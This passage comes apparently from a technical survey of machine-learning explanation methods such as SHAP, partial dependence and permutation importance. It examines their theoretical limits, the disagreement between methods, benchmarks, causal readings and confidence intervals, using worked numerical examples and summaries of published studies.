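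Take a credit model that uses only income. Completeness leaves no choice about the attribution, which has to be the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the applicant earns 30 thousand, and half of the background rows have an income of 10 thousand and half an income of 50 thousand. Here are five possible models:

| Model | Score at 10 | Score at 25 | Score at 30 | Score at 35 | Score at 50 | Attribution at 30 |
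|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | −2 |

Models A, B and C give income the same attribution, but a small rise in income would raise the score in A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C. Models A, D and E give identical scores between 25 and 35, but their attributions are 2, 0 and −2. The attribution depends on the scores at 10 and 50, which don't determine how the score changes near 30.

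Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls near 30. Any rule must treat A and B alike. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of features and any pair of local behaviours the user wants to tell apart. The result requires that the background include values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain functions like those in the table, as neural networks of moderate size are.

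This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might never behave like model B. But the problem also appears on average in very simple models. Take f = ax² − x at x = 1, with a background whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.75. The attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4. If we draw a from a standard normal distribution, that happens 31% of the time.

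Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

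I think SHAP is still sound, since an attribution of 2 correctly measures how far the applicant's score is above average. Some people mistakenly read it as a prediction of what a small change would do. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

### Asking the model directly

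They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether the score rises with income near 30, we can compute it at incomes of 28, 29, 31 and 32. For a single feature, these scores trace a short piece of the individual conditional expectation curve, one of the oldest plots in this family, so we can use that curve to answer a question that we can't answer with SHAP.

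Testing a model directly takes many more runs when many features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output can't change faster than their inputs, and ask whether moving ten features by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, testing one feature takes five runs.

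Another option is to assume more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how informative an explanation is by how many candidate functions it rules out. Common local explanations rule out too few under weak assumptions about the model, but they become informative if we know that the model is simple or robust. Simplicity isn't always enough, though. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives very simple functions of correlated features that no set of single-feature scores can represent, and scores groups of features instead.

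### Features that guarantee a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features.

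Suppose a model approves every small loan, but approves a large loan only if the applicant has a steady income, savings and a clean credit history. The four features are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its two values. An applicant who meets all three conditions asks for a large loan and gets it.

The three conditions guarantee approval whatever the size of the loan, and dropping any of them removes the guarantee. So they are relevant, and the size of the loan is irrelevant. To get its Shapley value, we need the approval rate before and after we learn that the loan is large:

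| Conditions already known | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | −0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Loan size is equally likely to be in each of the four positions, so its Shapley value is the average change, −0.27. The other three features each get 0.23, so loan size has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

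A model with a numerical output needs only two features to produce a more extreme case. Suppose it returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the prediction, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 0, while that of x₂ is −0.5.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the negative value in the loan example makes sense, because large loans are harder to get and the size of this one counted against the applicant. SHAP measures how much each feature raised or lowered the expected outcome, which is different from logical relevance, or whether the feature helps secure the outcome. I find this reply persuasive for the loan, but less so for the second example, where x₁ gets zero only because two opposite contributions cancel.

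We can make Shapley values reflect logical relevance by changing the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, each of the three conditions then gets ⅓ and the loan's size gets 0. But the new values can't be negative, so they no longer show what counted against the applicant. They are also nearly useless for models with smooth outputs. In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, guaranteeing a prediction almost always requires the exact values of both features, so each feature gets ½ almost everywhere.

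### When can we drop a feature?

Analysts often discard features with a low mean absolute SHAP value. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even when the score is exactly zero. In their counterexample the data lie on a ring. The model's predictions on the ring clearly depend on x₁, but x₁ has a marginal SHAP value of zero at every point of it. This is possible because marginal removal also runs the model off the ring. (More generally, explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can be manipulated.)

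Their remedy takes one extra step:

1. Shuffle every column of the data separately, so that the features become independent.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled rows as the background too.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

If a feature's SHAP values are zero at every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model ignores the feature on all those combinations, including the real ones. Small but non-zero SHAP values still limit how much the model can depend on the feature. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP's output, even if it estimates the true Shapley values badly.

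The bound is too loose to be useful for the scores analysts usually call small. With ten features, an average of 0.01 only bounds the squared error by 1, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. To guarantee a typical error below 0.1, the average must be below 0.0001, or below 0.000001 with 100 features. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, so it could be larger on real rows if they make up a small part of the shuffled data.

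Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for selecting features. The shuffling makes a common practice safer, but refitting the model without a feature tests more directly whether we need it.

### What practitioners do about disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used local explanations (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numerical scores weren't comparable between methods.

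Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives income +5, age −3 and debt +2, while another gives income +3, age −4 and debt −1:

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share with the same position too | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
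| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure of agreement and not at all on another, so a claim that methods "often disagree" means little unless we know which measure was used.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal-risk scores, credit data, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. In most pairs of explanations for the news data, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

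Part of the disagreement probably arises because some methods report slopes and others report slopes multiplied by distances, which can differ even for a linear model. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient times the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third appealed to intuition about the features. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation that matches what the user already believes can't reveal that the model works differently.

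The paper also reports that 86% of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, or 12 people, either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. The interviews are good evidence that the problem is familiar, but both samples are too small to show how common each response is.

### Choosing a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more principled way to choose between explanation methods. They show that eight methods, including KernelSHAP, LIME, the gradient and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss that measures the fit.

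Take the model x² at x = 1. Its slope there is 2, and its average slope between 0 and 1 is 1. Both numbers give a straight line through the model's value at 1:

| Input | Model | Line with slope 2 | Line with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The gradient better describes the effect of small changes, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 better describes the effect of returning to the baseline, but no straight line describes both well. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalises this by showing that an explanation that fits a model well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

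We should choose the neighbourhood based on the changes we care about, and then choose the method. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more troubling for SHAP, because it shows that the explanation can fit the model badly right around the input being explained.

### Tests with known answers

If practitioners can't tell which explanation is right, a benchmark might help. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that the correct attributions would be known in advance. Each network isolates one behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a feature that cancels another.

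Nearly every method got the weighted sum exactly right, but interactions were harder. In one test, where a switch determines the weight of a continuous feature, integrated gradients had no error, while a sampling-based Shapley estimator had a mean squared error of 0.073.

That result depends on what the benchmark counts as correct. Suppose a feature's weight is 1 with the switch off and 3 with it on, so the prediction is 6 when the feature is 2 and the switch is on. Relative to a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 4 for the feature and 2 for the switch. The plain gradient times the input also had no error, which implies that the benchmark's answer is 6 for the feature and 0 for the switch. The "known" answer therefore depends on a convention for dividing interactions, and the benchmark counts SHAP's use of a different convention as error.

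Other failures are real, such as KernelSHAP's error of 0.47 on the test with cancelling features, compared with 0.055 for the sampling estimator. Lee and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's linear regression. But the regression is exact when it includes every group of features, so the error probably arose because KernelSHAP evaluated too few groups.

The benchmark is most convincing as a way to find software bugs. A popular library's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 63 on a test where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to zero.

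### Tests without known answers

For most real models nobody knows the correct attributions, so researchers test explanations by changing the input and watching the output. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read scanned documents using text, layout and images. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall.

I treat that ranking with some caution. Many of the metrics replace parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they resemble occlusion more than SHAP. The metrics also didn't all agree, and Saifullah and colleagues found two of them unreliable. One was infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the change in the output when we perturb the input.

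Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a fault in the same metric, infidelity, by deliberately damaging explanations. They shuffled the values along each feature's curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. Infidelity did not reliably detect the damage. Two other common metrics, which favor explanations concentrated on a few features, scored damaged explanations better than intact ones.

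Stability is another popular criterion. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations by how little they change when we add slight noise to the input, duplicate a feature or retrain the model. The score is 1/(1 + D), where D is the average change. An explanation method that gave the same numbers for every input and every model would get a perfect score, so stability is useful only alongside a test of faithfulness, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge.

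### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing whether an explanation describes how the model uses its features by trying to predict the model's output from it. For partial dependence, they read off each feature's curve and add up the values. For SHAP, they first make a curve for each feature by averaging its SHAP values over rows where the feature has similar values. Then they measure how much of the variance of the model's predictions the sum reproduces on new rows.

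On 13 real datasets, SHAP reproduced 80% of the variance, accumulated local effects 71%, partial dependence 70% and LIME 54%. On artificial data with independent features, partial dependence was slightly better than SHAP in all five designs, as expected from the earlier result about sums of single-feature curves.

The running example shows how correlation changes the result. The SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ. Averaged over rows with the same x₁, it becomes x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1), which is the same curve that accumulated local effects gave. We can compute the share of the variance that the two curves reproduce together:

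| Curves | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 33% | 34% |
| Averaged SHAP values | 33% | 99% |

Averaging over real rows picks up the nearly additive behaviour that we found earlier at ρ = 0.9, so part of SHAP's lead may come from the averaging and not from the SHAP values. Selbæk and Hammer checked this by averaging the model's own predictions in the same way, without using any explanation method. After rescaling every curve to fit as well as possible, this control reproduced 78% of the variance, compared with 81% for partial dependence and 82% for SHAP. The SHAP values add something, but the differences are small.

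The averaged SHAP curves can also score highly without revealing the model's formula. Even at ρ = 0.9, they would predict badly for a row with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The choice of test has legal consequences in American lending. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask which test of accuracy the stated reasons should pass.

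Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published criteria for faithfulness, which fall into three groups. The first group requires attributions to predict changes in the output. The second requires the output to change when we remove the features listed in an explanation, and the third requires it to stay the same when we keep only those features. These criteria can conflict. Suppose a film review contains two sentences that would each be enough for a positive rating, and an explanation lists only one of them. The rating stays positive whether we keep only that sentence or remove it, so the explanation meets the third requirement but fails the second. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until we decide what we are using the explanation to claim.

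Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by baseline SHAP, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Effect on its own | Shapley value | Effect of correcting it |
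|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

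Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them doesn't always work. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and the notice would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues find better legal support for the choice of baseline. Since the notice has to explain why the lender refused, the comparison should be with an applicant who only just qualified. The law doesn't determine how to divide the joint penalty, but the bank's procedure allows related features to count as one factor. Treating credit history and credit use this way would give the pair a value of 4 and rank it first under either version of the penalty.

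## When do the explanations say anything about the world behind the data?

So far, we have mostly used the methods to describe models. We can sometimes also use them to draw conclusions about the world, but only under assumptions about the data and the model's quality. These assumptions differ between methods.

### When partial dependence shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate causal effects without an experiment. Suppose we could set feature j to z for everyone. Under Pearl's conditions, the average outcome would be

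(1/n) × [m(z, r₁) + m(z, r₂) + … + m(z, rₙ)],

where m gives the true average outcome for each combination of feature values, and rᵢ stands for row i's values of the other features. If we replace m with the fitted model f, we get PD_j(z). The plot therefore estimates a causal effect if three conditions hold:

- The model is accurate, so that f is close to m.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every chain of influences between feature j and the outcome that starts with an arrow into feature j. Such a path usually comes from a common cause of both.
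- Feature j doesn't affect any of the other features.

We can't check the last two without knowing something about what causes what. In the walking-speed data, height probably affects both weight and speed, so the plot for weight rightly holds height fixed. But age also affects both weight and speed, and it isn't in the data, so the plot for weight may include some of the effect of age. The plot for height holds weight fixed, so it leaves out any effect that height has through weight.

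Adding features doesn't always help. Suppose a college admits applicants who are good at either maths or sport. Among its students, those who are bad at maths must be good at sport, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants. In the same way, holding fixed a common effect of two causes can create an association between them, and so open a new back-door path.

Zhao and Hastie apply this reasoning to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't affect the other features and that those features block all the back-door paths. In the plots, predicted prices hardly change with nitrogen oxide concentration until it is high, and then they drop. A missing common cause could also produce this drop, so Zhao and Hastie don't treat it as an established effect. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses for more careful studies to test.

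### When an effect passes through another feature

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an example where the causal reading fails badly. Parental income P is uniform between 0 and 1.5. School funding F is 2P³ plus noise, and a graduate's starting salary is F − P² plus noise. Income therefore lowers salary directly but raises it through funding.

Suppose a model has learned the salary formula perfectly. Funding averages about 1.69, so the partial dependence on income is 1.69 − P². If we really set everyone's income to P, funding would change too, and the average salary would be 2P³ − P².

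| Income | Partial dependence | Average salary if we set everyone's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.56 | 4.5 |

The plot falls throughout, although raising income from 0 to 1.5 would raise the average salary by 4.5. More data wouldn't help, since the model is already perfect. The plot shows only how the prediction changes with income when each school's funding stays the same. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence always shows this direct effect on the prediction.

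To show the total effect, they need a causal model of the features from the analyst. When income changes, the program updates funding according to that model and then recalculates the prediction. The result depends on the causal model being correct, and even then the predictive model can be wrong. When a random forest was trained on data from this example, its direct-effect curve for income rose, while the true curve falls. This is probably because income and funding are so closely related that the forest can't separate their effects.

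The Boston data show a similar reversal. House prices tend to rise with distance from the main employment centres, but the forest's individual curves fall. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the centres, all else being equal, but that central areas have drawbacks, such as crime. Someone deciding where to build needs to know which of these two effects the plot shows.

### Confidence intervals that include refitting

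Even without a causal claim, we may want to know how close a plot or score is to the one we would get from the true average outcome m. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) take that plot or score as the target in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. They separate the three sources of error we saw for partial dependence: systematic errors of the learning algorithm (bias), differences between models trained on different samples (learner variance), and averaging over a limited number of rows.

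If the algorithm's predictions are right on average across training samples, so is the partial dependence plot, because it is an average of predictions. Permutation importance can still be wrong on average when features are correlated. The score is the squared error on the shuffled rows minus the squared error on the original rows, and differences between models refitted on new training samples add to both errors. If the models differ more on the shuffled rows, where there are few data, the score is too high on average. Conditional permutation keeps the rows realistic, so the two contributions cancel.

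To include learner variance in a confidence interval, we can do the following:

1. Split the data at random into training and test rows.
2. Train a model and compute its plot or score on the test rows.
3. Repeat this about 15 times, then compute the average and variance of the results.
4. Multiply the variance by 1/m + (test rows / training rows), where m is the number of refits. The square root is the standard error.

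The refits share most of their rows, so the usual formula, which multiplies by 1/m alone as if each refit used fresh data, gives an interval that is too narrow. With 15 refits and 63% of the rows used for training, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

Molnar and colleagues tested 95% intervals on two artificial targets with linear models, decision trees and random forests, using 100 or 1,000 rows. They ran each combination 10,000 times and counted how often the interval contained the right value:

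| Data for each refit | Partial dependence | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | 95% | 94–95% |
| Resampled, no correction | 33–59% | 21–68% |
| Resampled, with correction | 80–98% | 59–99% |

The correction helps a great deal, but the intervals are often still too narrow, especially for permutation importance in linear models. More refits made coverage worse because they narrowed the intervals without adding data.

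The "right value" in these tests was the algorithm's average explanation across training samples, not the explanation of m. A linear model fitted to a curved relationship could therefore have a reliable interval around the wrong curve. The intervals measure how much the explanation would vary with new data, not its bias.

Accounting for variation between refits can still change a study's conclusions considerably. Molnar and colleagues computed conditional permutation importance with 15 refits of a random forest that predicts heart disease from the records of 918 patients. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram had intervals that excluded zero. Cholesterol's interval included zero, although a single forest had ranked it near the top.

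### What an importance score allows us to conclude

A feature can have high permutation importance without being related to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. The feature x₁ and the outcome y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The model is f = x₁ − x₂.

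This model always predicts 0 on real rows, which is the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks its link with x₂, so the error becomes y − x₁′ + x₂. These three terms are independent, so the squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The permutation importance of x₁ is therefore 2, although x₁ is unrelated to y.

Real training can produce such models. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, a linear model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. The term was close to zero on the original rows, but permutation importance counted both features as relevant.

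Part of the problem remains even when the features are independent. If we toss two fair coins and the outcome is 1 only when exactly one lands heads, a perfect model needs both coins. Shuffling either one makes the model wrong half the time, even though knowing only one coin's result doesn't help predict the outcome.

Ewald and colleagues work out what we can conclude from a nonzero value of each score. A feature is *associated* with the outcome if it carries information about the outcome, and *conditionally associated* if it carries information about the outcome beyond what certain other features provide.

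| Nonzero score | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Among rows with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the others | Associated |
| Fall in loss from a model trained on this feature alone | Best possible models | Associated |
| Conditional permutation importance | None | Conditionally associated, given all the others |
| Rise in loss after refitting without the feature | Best possible models | Conditionally associated, given all the others |
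| SAGE value with conditional removal | Best possible model | Associated, alone or given some set of the others |

If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, its true conditional permutation importance is zero for any model, however bad. The feature's real value and its replacement are statistically interchangeable, so replacing it can't change the expected loss. This requires drawing the replacements from the feature's distribution given the other features, and a score estimated from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero.

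A score of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose older people walk at the same average speed as younger ones, but their speeds vary more. Age is then associated with speed, but the best model under squared error ignores age, so all of age's scores are zero. For some scores, a zero does show independence if the model is the best possible one under cross-entropy loss, which is computed from predicted probabilities.

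The kind of association that matters depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know whether a blood test is informative needs to know whether its result is associated with the disease. To decide whether to keep the test when other results are available, the doctor needs the conditional association given those results. Neither association shows whether changing the measured substance would treat the disease.

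### Average the models or the explanations?

Several rows of the table require the best possible model, which nobody has. We can get closer by training several models, then either averaging the importance scores computed for each one or averaging their predictions and computing the scores once for the combined model.

Paillard and colleagues show that the second approach is better for scores based on refitting and for SAGE. If one model's prediction is too high by 1 and another's is too low by 1, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has none. Averaging the scores afterwards can't remove these errors, because each score already contains them. If the errors come from variance and not from bias, combining B models first multiplies the error in the refitting score by about

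ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and ρ = 0.5, the error falls to 55% of what it would be if we averaged the scores.

The analysis assumes that the model's loss approaches the best possible loss as the data grow. For marginal SAGE, it also assumes that no combination of feature values within the range of the data is too rare, which limits how strongly the features can be correlated.

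The choice matters much less for permutation importance, ordinary or conditional. By our earlier formula, the score with independent features is 2 × the average of T × T*, where T is the feature's part of the model and T* is its part of the true relationship. This is linear in T, so averaging the models first gives the same result as averaging their scores. The same is true of partial dependence, even with correlated features, so Molnar and colleagues, who average plots, would get the same plot by averaging the models first.

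Combining the models first gave more accurate refitting scores and separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably in tests with neural networks on three artificial functions, each with 20 features and 512 rows. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted tree models together explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass had clearer scores with the combined model, while their averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero. The artificial tests are stronger evidence because their correct scores are known.

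### Confidence intervals for SHAP scores

Analysts often report mean absolute or mean squared SHAP values without a measure of uncertainty. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show how to build confidence intervals for both. They define these means using the marginal SHAP values of the true average outcome m, not those of the fitted model.

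Computing the score from the fitted model and adding an ordinary confidence interval doesn't work, because the interval doesn't account for the model's error. Suppose the truth is our running example with ρ = 0, but the fitted model's predictions are all 10% too small. The SHAP values of x₁ are then also 10% too small, and their mean square is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 instead of 2. With more test rows, the interval would shrink around 1.62.

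The solution is to use the model's errors on the outcomes to estimate how far off the score is. The program multiplies each error by a weight that reflects how much an error at that input affects the score, then adds the average of these products to the score. In the example, the ideal weights would raise the score from 1.62 to 1.98, reducing its error from 0.38 to 0.02. In practice, the program also has to estimate the weights.

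The mean absolute value needs an extra step because the correction requires a slope, and the absolute value has no slope at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that they make sharper as the sample grows.

They prove that the corrected estimates approach a normal distribution around the right value, given suitable estimates of the model and the weights. They also assume that outcomes are bounded, that mixing feature values from different rows never produces an impossible combination, and that such mixtures aren't too much more common than the same combinations in real data. For two jointly normal features, this last assumption, which they call mild, holds only if the correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the theory wouldn't cover our running example at ρ = 0.9. The guarantee is also for large samples, and doesn't establish how many rows are enough.

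### Separating interaction from dependence

Even an exact importance score may not show why a feature helps. The predictive power of a set of features is the variance in the outcome explained by the best model that uses only those features. Interactions can make the predictive power of two features together greater than the sum of their separate powers, while dependence between the features usually makes them partly redundant. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that these effects can cancel exactly.

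This happens in our running example at a correlation of about 0.47. Each feature alone explains 3.9 of the variance, and together they explain 7.8. An additive model with independent features would show the same pattern, so knowing the predictive power of every set of features isn't enough to detect the interaction.

The DIP decomposition (short for "disentangling interactions and dependencies") solves this by fitting one more kind of model. To analyse a feature, we fit the best model that doesn't let it interact with the others. The additional variance that the full model explains is the contribution of interactions. Whatever then remains of the difference between the joint predictive power and the two separate ones is due to dependence. For the running example, this gives:

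| ρ | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction | Dependence | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.47 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.09 | 10.09 | 0.08 | −9.22 | 11.04 |

The refitting score of x₁ is the sum of its own predictive power, the interaction and the dependence. This gives 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 at ρ = 0 and 10.09 + 0.08 − 9.22 = 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, the same scores as before. The score is low at ρ = 0.9 because x₂ can easily replace x₁, and the interaction is small there because the model is nearly additive.

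Dependence can also make features more useful together. In an example from König and colleagues, homework adds 4 points to an exam result and a review session adds 2, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone doesn't help predict the result, because students at the session gain 2 points from it but lose as much, on average, from having done less homework. Attendance becomes informative once we know who did the homework. The dependence contributes +0.75 to the joint predictive power of 3, even though the features don't interact.

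König and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 6,496 wines. Residual sugar had one of the highest refitting scores for predicting quality, but little predictive power alone. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite relationships with quality, so each relationship is hidden unless we know both features. Citric acidity was one of the best single predictors, but its refitting score was near zero because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity. DIP compares each feature with all the others at once, so they had to analyse the features in pairs to find which were responsible.
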